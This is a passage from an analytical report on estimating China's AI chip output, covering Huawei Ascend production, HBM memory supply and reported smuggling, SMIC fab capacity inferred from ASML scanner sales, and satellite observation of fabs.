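People who want to sell more American chips to China can cite the higher estimates. They can argue that if Huawei already ships 800,000 chips a year, refusing to sell Nvidia's chips mostly gives Huawei customers and the revenue to improve its products. Patel and colleagues publish the highest estimate but reject this argument. They attribute Huawei's output largely to foreign dies and memory, so they favor cutting off both. They expected the supply of Chinese memory to limit Huawei to 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 unless it obtained more memory from abroad.

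Their forecast for Chinese high-bandwidth memory is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips, but Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output is five times as high. The largest part of the difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei appears to have designed to work without high-bandwidth memory. The controls seem to have reduced the speed of Huawei's chips more than the number it could make. Forecasts based on Huawei continuing to make the same product did not account for this.

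The choice of definition would have affected policy under two rules that Moolenaar proposed in a letter of August 2025. The first would have let the United States sell China only chips slightly better than the best that China could make domestically in commercial quantities. The second would have limited China's total computing power to 10% of America's. To apply the first rule, officials would have needed an estimate of chips with Chinese dies. By December, Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all". If he was right, the 910C should not have counted towards the threshold. To apply the second rule, officials would have needed to count every chip that Huawei ships, including those with TSMC dies, because they all add to China's computing power. If officials had used 200,000 for both rules and the true number of shipments was 805,000, they would have left out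 about 600,000 chips when deciding how many more to sell.

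## Whether memory shipments reveal how many AI chips are made

In 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make only 250,000–300,000 AI chips in 2026 because memory would be in short supply. They expected SMIC to make logic dies for far more chips than that, so they estimated how many HBM stacks China would have and divided by the number in each chip. Analysts can apply the same method to the whole world.

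In some ways, HBM is an even better basis for counting AI chips than CoWoS packaging. Three listed companies make nearly all of it. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. Apart from AI chips, only a few products, such as supercomputer processors, use HBM. Chip designers also publish how many gigabytes of HBM each chip has, while TSMC keeps its yields and packaging capacity secret. HBM is also the largest expense in making an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $31.5 billion on it in 2025, or 60% of the cost of their chips' components.

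### Sizing the market

The memory makers don't regularly report HBM revenue separately, but they sometimes give enough detail to work it out. SK Hynix said HBM made up roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and reached nearly $2 billion two quarters later. Epoch AI divides a supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share to estimate worldwide HBM revenue.

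An error in a supplier's market share changes the result more when the share is small. If Micron earned $2 billion from HBM in a quarter, a share of 21% implies a market of $9.5 billion, and a share of 18% implies $11.1 billion, or 17% more. The same three-point error in SK Hynix's share, 50% instead of 53%, would change the result by only 6%. But an analyst who starts from SK Hynix first has to estimate how much of its DRAM revenue came from HBM.

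| World HBM revenue | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $3.5bn | $4.9bn | $7.5bn | $18.4bn |
| 2025 | $6.5bn | $7.9bn | $9.5bn | $11.2bn | $35.1bn |

Micron has put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI checked its quarterly figures against Micron's totals while building the series, so the match between them does not independently confirm Epoch AI's figures.

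### From revenue to chips

To turn memory revenue into chips, an analyst needs the price of a gigabyte and the number of gigabytes in each chip:

chips = HBM revenue × packaging yield ÷ (gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte)

The table applies this to $35 billion of HBM. It assumes a packaging yield of 95% and a price of $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses for smuggled memory. Actual prices differ between generations of HBM.

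| If all the memory went into | HBM per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 27.7 million | 27.7 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15.7 million | 15.7 million |
| B200 | 192 GB | 11.5 million | 29 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7.7 million | 19 million |

Memory that would have supplied 100 H100s is enough for only 28 B300s, so an analyst who ignored the change of model would greatly overestimate the growth in the number of chips. The four designers' spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, while spending on packaging rose only 2.1-fold. Memory is a somewhat better guide to computing power than to the number of chips. For a given amount of memory, computing power (last column) varies by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.6 for the number of chips, because the newer chips are also faster.

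Memory per chip could also fall. Early reports said Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra would have a terabyte of memory, but Epoch AI cites later reports that Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce and expensive. The same memory shipments would then be enough for about five times as many chips. In a forecast of 2028 chip output, Nvidia's choice could matter more than any error in the estimated size of the memory market.

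Even exact HBM revenue figures would not show who received the memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took about 66% of the market in 2024 and 90% in 2025, but it calculates these shares by multiplying its own chip counts by the memory in each chip, so they can only serve as a check on those counts. TrendForce's estimates for the four designers in 2025 add up to 95%. The two sources agree closely on Nvidia's share, at 68% and 69%, but TrendForce puts AMD's at 10% and Epoch AI puts it at 7%, a difference of about $1 billion of memory.

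Memory shipments set a tight upper limit on chip production when chip designers use nearly all the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that they took 97% of it in the last quarter of 2025, so a much higher chip count for that quarter would require more HBM than manufacturers made. Memory shipments are also evidence against the hypothetical claim, discussed earlier, that Nvidia made 10 million two-die chips in 2025. Ten million B300s would have needed about $45 billion of HBM, more than the whole market. The same number of B200s would have needed $30 billion, leaving $5 billion for competitors that used more than $7 billion.

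Memory shipments don't show exactly when chips are made, because companies can hold memory in stock before using it. Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the raw materials that Nvidia held for AI chips in January 2026. That would be $1.4 billion of HBM, enough for about 330,000 B300s that had not yet been made. Estimates of chip production based on memory shipments will therefore be too high when a company is building up stock and too low when it is using stock up.

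### China's stockpile in the figures

China had the largest known stockpile of HBM. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on HBM that required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western AI chip designers, sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung.

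Epoch AI sees signs of this rush in its figures. In the last quarter of 2024, $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36% of the market, did not go to the four American designers. Seven million stacks of 16 GB each would have cost $1.3–1.7 billion, so they could account for more than half of that amount. The value of HBM not going to the four designers fell to about $940 million in the next quarter, after the controls took effect.

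The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The four designers' share stayed between 64% and 68% throughout 2024, so the proportion going to others barely changed during the rush. Only the dollar amount jumped, and that depends on the estimated size of the market in a single quarter. Nobody could have worked out the size of the stockpile from the remainder either. The remainder came to about $6 billion over 2024, while 13 million stacks would have cost $2.5–3.1 billion. Other chip designers, stocks held by manufacturing partners and errors in the model account for the rest.

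### How many chips the stockpile could supply

At eight stacks per chip, the stockpile would supply 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs only if Huawei received all of it and no packages failed. Epoch AI estimates how much of the stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. These contain 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei used 7.6 million.
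3. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough to attempt 350,000 more 910Cs and finish 280,000.

The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so it depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei received 80% of the stacks. Huawei could finish 150,000 more chips if it received 70%, and 410,000 more if it received 90%.

Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, after which Huawei would depend on CXMT. They thought CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs at eight stacks each, which was the lower end of their forecast. They concluded that without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

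### The forecast against 2026

The table shows which kinds of memory account for the gap between this forecast and Epoch AI's much higher estimate for 2026.

| Memory in the chip | Forecast by Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM | none | 510,000 |
| Other memory | none | 750,000 |
| Total | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million |

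On these figures, the forecast for Chinese memory was quite accurate, especially in gigabytes. The forecast was two million stacks, which would hold 32 million GB at the 910C's 16 GB per stack. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips are Ascend 950DTs, which it expects to have four 24 GB stacks each. To supply them, CXMT would have to make about 34 million GB if, as Epoch AI assumes, a fifth of packages fail and CXMT sells a quarter of its HBM to Huawei's competitors. That is about 1.4 million of the larger stacks, so the forecast was about 40% too high in stacks.

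However, Epoch AI takes CXMT's wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, so the two estimates that agree are not fully independent. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Since a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, most of that growth comes too late to add to the chips finished in 2026. Epoch AI notes that allowing for the gradual increase and the delay cuts its estimate of chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

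The chip forecast failed mainly because of the Ascend 950PR, the version apparently designed to work without HBM. This version accounts for about 60% of the difference between the two totals. Its memory can transfer 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's. In a photograph said to show the chip, the memory modules also sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks they resemble LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

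Patel and colleagues had considered and rejected this option, writing that slower memory was unsuitable for running leading language models on a large scale. Huawei avoided much of the problem by dividing the work between two chips. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data transfer. It then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires reading its stored parameters repeatedly. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at the second. Patel and colleagues should therefore have counted chips without HBM, even though they were right that such chips would be poor at the second stage.

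The other 40% of the difference comes from foreign memory. Epoch AI attributes 280,000 chips to the leftover stockpile, 150,000 to HBM smuggled in 2025 and 80,000 to HBM smuggled in 2026. The forecast explicitly excluded smuggling, so its only clear error here concerns the leftover stockpile.

Counting LPDDR shipments instead would not reveal how many 950PRs are made, because phones use far more of it. The 750,000 950PRs need 96 million GB, about as much as 8 million phones with 12 GB each, and phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. Counting HBM also misses some chips from outside China. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which Epoch AI compares to the 950PR, uses graphics memory instead of HBM, so HBM shipments can't be used to estimate how many Nvidia makes.

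### CXMT's slow start

Recent news suggests that even an estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high for 2026. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, meaning production before the process is fully proven, and said mass production could follow in 2027.

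In late October, two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that only 20–30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, SK Hynix gets between two and four times as much working memory from the same number of stacks. CXMT planned to go ahead anyway and expected limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

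HBM3 would be good enough for the 950DT, so Huawei doesn't have to wait for CXMT's HBM3E. Any HBM3E wafers that CXMT started in November would not be in finished chips until about April 2027. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. If so, the 2025 forecast for Chinese memory was too high, even though the forecast for chips was much too low.

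### Huawei's unnamed supplier

Downing also notes that Huawei ships chips with its own brand of HBM without saying who makes it. One possible maker is SwaySure, a state-controlled memory company in Shenzhen. According to *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), media reports and semiconductor analysts have suggested that Huawei is building and running DRAM fabs with SwaySure, as part of a network of at least 11 fabs. Huawei denies this. An estimate based on CXMT's output would miss any HBM from such fabs.

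Huawei is also working on a new memory design. *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026) reports that its data pins are twice as dense as those in the memory the two Korean companies now mass-produce. Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, adds that the design bonds five layers of silicon together and that Huawei will present it at a conference in February 2027. A conference paper is not evidence of production, but if Huawei does make this memory, analysts will need to know how many gigabytes each stack holds and how many stacks go into a chip before they can use shipments of it to count Ascends.

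### Smuggled memory

Smuggling is the hardest part of China's supply to measure. Epoch AI estimates it from the published monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It treats any revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled memory and converts that revenue to a quantity at $15 per gigabyte. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the scheme, believed it had stopped, since the companies' revenue had returned to normal, but they did not rule out other sources of smuggled memory.

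US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a complete package can be exported depends on its processor. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a way to exploit this. According to the summary in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), one smuggler designs processors too weak to be useful in any data centre. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them, and the packages go to Hong Kong as ordinary processors. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away.

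This trade would distort a count based on shipments. The memory makers' accounts would show ordinary sales to customers outside China, and the packaging plants would appear to have made AI chips that nobody will use. Many of the stacks also crack or warp when the workshops remove them, so the number shipped would overstate the number that end up in Ascend chips. Nobody has published a reliable total for this trade. Stan quotes TechRadar's criticism that the report relies on anonymous dealers and reports no shipment volumes or seizures. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

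The price is more informative. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. This rise fits Epoch AI's assumption that China would use up its stockpile in 2026. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 GB, the price is $110–170 per gigabyte, or 7 to 11 times what Epoch AI assumes. Distributors probably receive much less than the final buyer pays, but if the prices they charge have also risen, Epoch AI's method overestimates the amount of memory smuggled in 2026.

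At $4,000 each, the four memory stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI guesses that the whole chip sells for about $20,000. That may help explain why Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT. Stan reports that Huawei has told customers the chip will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If customers buy the memory themselves, an analyst counting 960DTs will have to trace the purchases of many companies instead of one.

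## Whether fab capacity can be inferred from equipment shipments

Memory limited how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2026, but estimates of its output also depend on how many 7 nm-class wafers SMIC can process, which SMIC doesn't publish. One way to estimate this is to count SMIC's machines, because every wafer has to go through each stage of the process and a fab can finish no more wafers than its scarcest type of machine can handle. Lithography scanners are the most useful machines to count, because ASML makes nearly all the advanced ones and Chinese companies can't yet make substitutes.

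### From scanners to wafers

The formula is:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × hours per month × availability ÷ exposures per wafer

"Wafers per hour" refers to single exposures. A wafer that needs 30 exposures goes through a scanner 30 times.

SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips with immersion DUV scanners, which print finer lines than other DUV machines because a film of liquid covers the wafer during exposure. ASML (2015) rated one widely used model, the NXT:1980Di, at 275 wafers an hour. The model's product page, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, lists an average uptime of more than 97%.

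The number of exposures is harder to find. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a count of about 19 multipatterning masks for a 7 nm process without EUV, compared with about 10 for one with EUV. That count stops at the second layer of metal wiring, and a chip has more layers above it. The example below therefore assumes 30 immersion exposures per wafer. Suppose a fab has ten of these scanners and uses them only for 7 nm-class wafers:

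1. At 275 exposures an hour each, they could make about 2.0 million exposures in a 730-hour month.
2. If they are available 97% of the time, that falls to 1.95 million.
3. At 30 exposures per wafer, they could process 65,000 wafers a month.

This is too optimistic, because an available scanner doesn't always run at full speed. It loses time waiting for wafers, changing masks and exposing test wafers. ASML reports a record of 4,600 wafers a day for the NXT:2000i, a newer model. That is 70% of the 6,600 that an NXT:1980Di would expose running at its rated speed around the clock. The table shows how many wafers the ten scanners could process under different assumptions.

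| Exposures per wafer | 97% of rated output | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 102,000 wafers a month | 74,000 | 53,000 |
| 30 | 65,000 | 47,000 | 33,000 |
| 40 | 49,000 | 35,000 | 25,000 |

The results differ by a factor of four for the same ten machines. The estimate in the top row is almost certainly too high because it leaves out the upper layers.

The number of exposures per wafer also changes when a fab moves to a new process. A SemiWiki forum poster concluded from images of an opened chip that each of the two lowest metal layers in SMIC's N+2 process takes four exposures. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone processor made on the next process, N+3, which Epoch AI says Huawei also uses for the Ascend 950. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's N6 process, but only with much heavier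 multipatterning. If N+3 needs 40 exposures instead of 30, the same scanners can process a quarter fewer wafers.

Some forms of multipatterning need more deposition and etching machines instead of more scanner time. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints the finest transistor features as lines 128 nm apart, then deposits and etches material to turn them into lines 32 nm apart. Deposition and etching machines could therefore run short before scanners do.

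### The same calculation for EUV

AnandTech's *TSMC* (2020) gives speeds of 120–175 wafers an hour for EUV machines and reports that one EUV layer typically replaces three or four DUV layers. If we assume that a 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, ten machines rated at 150 wafers an hour and running at 70% of that rate could process about 38,000 wafers a month. ASML's newer machines are faster.

Making the 400,000 3 nm wafers that Epoch AI counts for TSMC in the last quarter of 2025, or 133,000 a month, would then require about 35 EUV machines. With 25 exposures per wafer and machines running at half their rated output, it would require about 61. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists worldwide sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. In 2020 TSMC estimated that it had about half of all active EUV machines. An outsider would need a current figure for that share to check Epoch AI's wafer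 count this way.

The speed of DUV scanners helps explain how SMIC makes chips without EUV. If a layer takes three or four DUV exposures, a scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour completes that layer on 70–90 wafers an hour, so about two DUV scanners can replace one EUV machine. The lack of EUV probably limits how small SMIC can print features more than it limits how many wafers SMIC can process.

### What the shipment records contain

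ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography machines in 2025, down from 380 and 38 in 2024. The company also breaks down its revenue by machine type and, separately, by region, but doesn't publish how many machines of each type went to each region.

ASML's revenue breakdowns by machine type and by country put bounds on China's share of immersion scanner sales. In 2025, immersion scanners made up 42% of ASML's machine revenue, EUV 48% and everything else about 10% (Roy, 2026, *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits*). China's share of machine revenue was 33%. China can't buy EUV machines, so even if it bought everything in the 10% category, immersion scanners for China must have made up at least 23% of machine revenue. China therefore accounted for between 55% and 79% of immersion revenue. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's immersion sales at roughly 130 machines in a typical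 year, so China probably received about 70 to 100.

Customs data can add dates and prices. Chinese and Dutch customs agencies publish the value and quantity of traded goods by tariff code and partner country. A high average price suggests immersion scanners rather than cheaper DUV machines, but the statistics don't identify the model or the fab. They can also give the wrong origin or destination when a machine travels through a third country.

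The most detailed figures come from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report the House Select Committee on the CCP published in October 2025. The five largest equipment makers gave the committee data on their Chinese customers. Their combined sales in China were $38 billion in their 2024 fiscal years, 39% of their revenue. China's share of the immersion scanners that ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. If ASML sold 130 immersion scanners in 2024, about 90 went to China.

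The inquiry also found that after the Dutch government restricted ASML's best immersion scanners in late 2023, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The NXT:1980i can make 7 nm chips too, and at that time only certain advanced Chinese fabs needed a licence to buy it. ASML's public accounts would not have shown this change because all three models count as immersion scanners.

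The committee names many of the largest customers but doesn't publish how much each bought. Its figures also depend on the companies' own data and include maintenance as well as machines. The table lists what each kind of record leaves out.

| Record | Model | Buyer | Installation | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's accounts | Type only | Region only | Not given | Only used machines that ASML sells |
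| Customs data | Tariff class only | Not given | Date of import only | Not identified |
| House inquiry | Given for some scanners | Named, without amounts | Not given | Not given |

Equipment sales to China include machines for foreign-owned fabs there, so they don't measure purchases by Chinese companies alone. A correct figure can also lead to a large error if someone applies it to the wrong region. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) needed a correction after ASML explained that 600 was its target for annual production capacity worldwide. ASML sold 279 DUV machines in total in 2025.

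### Estimates of China's capacity

In the April 2025 SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie expected SMIC to have an advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year. In September, Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis doesn't appear to have published a revision since.

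Other current estimates are lower. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers, apparently per month, and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a UBS estimate that China produces 30,000–50,000 wafers a month at 28/22 nm and below, and infers that 7 nm capacity is considerably smaller. Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity, but that difference would explain the gap only if more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity was idle or still being brought into use.

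The forecasts differ just as much. Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm class logic chips* quotes UBS as saying China was aiming for 150,000–160,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2027, about twice what SemiAnalysis expects from SMIC alone. Some of the difference could come from other companies. In August 2025 TrendForce cited a Financial Times report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that three new fabs dedicated to Huawei could eventually exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that the foundry group Hua Hong was expected to reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

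SMIC's published totals can't be used to determine how much advanced capacity it has. TrendForce gives SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 as 1.1 million wafers a month. SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* says the company counts in 200 mm equivalents, so this is about 490,000 wafers of 300 mm. Advanced capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would be 4% of that total and 60,000 would be 12%, and the total is consistent with either.

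The scanner formula can show whether SMIC would have enough machines for each estimate. The favourable case assumes 30 exposures per wafer and 70% of rated output, and the unfavourable case assumes 40 exposures and 50%.

| Estimate or target | Wafers a month | Scanners needed, favourable case | Scanners needed, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei, early 2026 | 20,000 | 5 | 8 |
| SemiAnalysis, end of 2025 | 45,000 | 10 | 18 |
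| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 60,000 | 13 | 24 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2027 | 80,000 | 18 | 32 |
| UBS on China's target, end of 2027 | 160,000 | 35 | 64 |

China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone, more than enough for any of these figures. If all 90 worked on 7 nm-class wafers, they could process between 226,000 and 420,000 a month. Scanner shipments therefore can't show whether Nikkei or SemiAnalysis is right, but the number of scanners doesn't rule out China's targets for 2027.

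### Huawei's equipment spending

For Huawei's own fabs, SemiAnalysis estimates spending instead of wafers. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) estimated that companies in Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27% more than in 2023. That would make the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world, although it had bought almost nothing in 2022.

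The estimate was made in October 2024, before the year ended. It implies spending of about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. But in September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools. The later figure may cover fewer companies, but SemiAnalysis doesn't explain the difference.

The inquiry by the House Select Committee on the CCP supports the general picture. Three companies that the committee links to Huawei (SwaySure, PST and SiEn) were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five equipment makers. If the $7.3 billion figure is right, the network accounted for roughly a fifth of what these makers earned in China.

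Converting $7.3 billion into a number of AI logic wafers would be misleading, because Huawei's network also includes memory, packaging and optics, and Patel and colleagues report that some of the machines serve as models for Chinese copies.

### When machines and records don't match

A fab may not start using a machine until long after buying it. Patel and colleagues explain that the United States usually signals new export controls in advance, and that matching Japanese and Dutch rules can come six months later or not at all. Chinese companies use the gap to order several years' worth of equipment. Some of the growth in sales also came from a backlog. Equipment makers told the House Select Committee on the CCP that when customers elsewhere cut back in 2023, the makers shipped Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022.

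Stockpiling makes recent sales a poor guide to current growth. China's share of ASML's sales fell from 33% in 2025 to about 14% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If both shares refer to machine sales, China's purchases fell from an average of €2 billion a quarter to about €0.9 billion. SMIC could still expand for years by installing scanners it already owns. An analyst who assumed that machines are used soon after delivery would overestimate capacity in 2024 and underestimate growth in 2026.

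Shell buyers, companies that buy machines for a restricted fab, mainly distort estimates for individual companies, because a national total would include the machines whichever company bought them. Patel and colleagues give the example of Pengjin, a start-up that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a Huawei-linked maker of advanced logic. PXW was on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, but Pengjin was not. The House inquiry found a possible example of the same practice in sales by Lam Research, an American equipment maker. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by $900 million, while its sales rose by $2 billion to companies that the United States restricted later.

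Two SMIC fabs present a similar problem because an overhead track, or wafer bridge, automatically carries wafers between them. One fab makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, while the other officially makes older chips and can import more equipment. Patel and colleagues treat the two as effectively one fab. They don't document any restricted wafers being processed on the second fab's machines, but the bridge makes this easy, so an upper estimate should include the machines in both. They also warn that a buyer can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any fab, so even a correct delivery address isn't reliable evidence of where the machine is used.

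The largest uncertainty is how many scanners are used for other products. The scanners that make 7 nm wafers also make 28 nm chips and memory. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT, which needs immersion multipatterning for its memory, should reach about 350,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026. If each wafer took 15 immersion exposures, CXMT would need about 37 scanners at 70% of their rated output. Many of the other scanners make older logic chips. In an emergency, though, the Chinese government could move some of these scanners to AI chips, so the current division doesn't limit how many AI chips China could make.

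Foreign sales records don't include Chinese-made scanners. Tom's Hardware reports that a Chinese company planned to make five immersion scanners in 2026, less than 4% of ASML's usual number. If these matched the NXT:1980Di, they could process about 23,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC at the end of 2025. They will probably process far fewer. Nobody has published their speed or accuracy, and AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* forecasts that the first commercially viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm will arrive between 2032 and 2038.

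The same forecast gives ASML 98.7% of the immersion market, so its sales are a good basis for counting immersion scanners. That share may be too high for some years, because Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 fiscal year. Counts of other equipment miss more, because Chinese companies supplied 14% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, mostly in areas other than lithography.

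Installed machines can also improve. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes upgrades that make scanners faster and more accurate, so a sales record from several years ago may understate what a scanner can do today. A bill before the US Congress would ban servicing. Sales records could then overstate capacity, because scanners without spare parts would spend more time out of use.

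### Why the result is only a ceiling

A fab with enough scanners may still lack other machines, trained staff or customers. SemiAnalysis estimates that fabs run at about 80% of capacity on average over the long term. It also reports that ASML expects about 10% of the world's installed capacity to be inefficient, partly because governments want their own fabs. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but it kept about 5% of its capacity for research and development.

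The ceiling is also for wafers, not working chips. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7 nm process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's N5 and N6. The simple yield formula then gives 39% for the 910C's dies and 57% for the 950's, compared with 18% and 35% at the defect density assumed earlier. If N+3 had the same defect density, the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would take fewer than 3,000 SMIC wafers a month instead of the 4,700 calculated earlier. That is less than a sixth of even Nikkei's figure, so the disagreement over SMIC's capacity has little effect on estimates of Huawei's output while memory is scarce, though it will matter more if China solves that shortage.

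Better records could bring the upper bound closer to actual capacity. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends that equipment makers sell only to the final user, notify the Commerce Department of exports, and fit their equipment with location tracking. Officials could then count the scanners in each fab instead of guessing how a national total is divided among fabs. They would still need to know which wafers those scanners were exposing to estimate AI chip production.

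## What satellite images and public records show about fabs

Sales records show roughly how many scanners went to China, but rarely which fab building they went to. A leading-edge fab takes years to build and covers tens of thousands of square metres, so commercial satellite images can show its construction from the start.

### The order in which a fab appears

The table gives the usual order of the visible signs, although many of them overlap.

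| Visible sign | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared and levelled land | Production is probably at least two years away | Limit of the whole site, including room for later phases |
| Frame and roof of the main building | Machines could arrive within months | Ceiling on cleanroom area |
| Gas and water treatment plants | The owner is preparing to run machines | Little, because they may also serve later phases |
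| Substation and power lines | Machines can run once connected | Most power the site could draw |
| Cooling towers and chillers | Production is near or under way | Most heat the site could give off |
| Lorries and full car parks | Machines are arriving or staff are at work | Very little |

Judging by TSMC's schedules, cleared land gives two to three years' notice of mass production, and a finished building gives a year or less. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its 5 nm and 3 nm site in Tainan, in January 2018, and planned to move machines into the first building in early 2019 and start volume production in early 2020 (TSMC, 2018). In Kumamoto, it broke ground in April 2022, finished construction in 2024 and began mass production that December, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC begins mass-producing chips at newly opened fab in Japan* (2024). But TSMC is experienced and had customers waiting,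 and a fab whose owner can't get machines may stand empty for much longer.

Large sites also grow in phases, and an analyst should count only the phases that are ready. TSMC plans 280,000 m² of cleanroom across five phases at Fab 22, its 2 nm site in Kaohsiung, according to a company statement that SemiWiki reposted. At the time of the statement, builders had only just completed the frame of the second phase.

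### From cleanroom area to wafers

The memory maker Micron decides how much cleanroom to build by forecasting demand, working out how many wafers that takes and then calculating the space those wafers need, as NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* explains. An outsider can work in the other direction:

wafers per month ≈ roof area × cleanroom share × wafers per month per square metre of cleanroom

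The last term has to come from fabs with published figures or estimates for both area and capacity.

| Fab | Process | Cleanroom | Wafers a month | Per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, three phases, 2018 plan | 5 nm | 160,000 m² | 83,000 | 0.52 |
| Fab 18, eight phases, late 2025 | 5 nm and 3 nm | 464,000 m² | up to 325,000 | up to 0.70 |
| Kumamoto, first fab | 28 nm to 12 nm | 45,000 m² | 40,000–50,000 | 0.9–1.1 |

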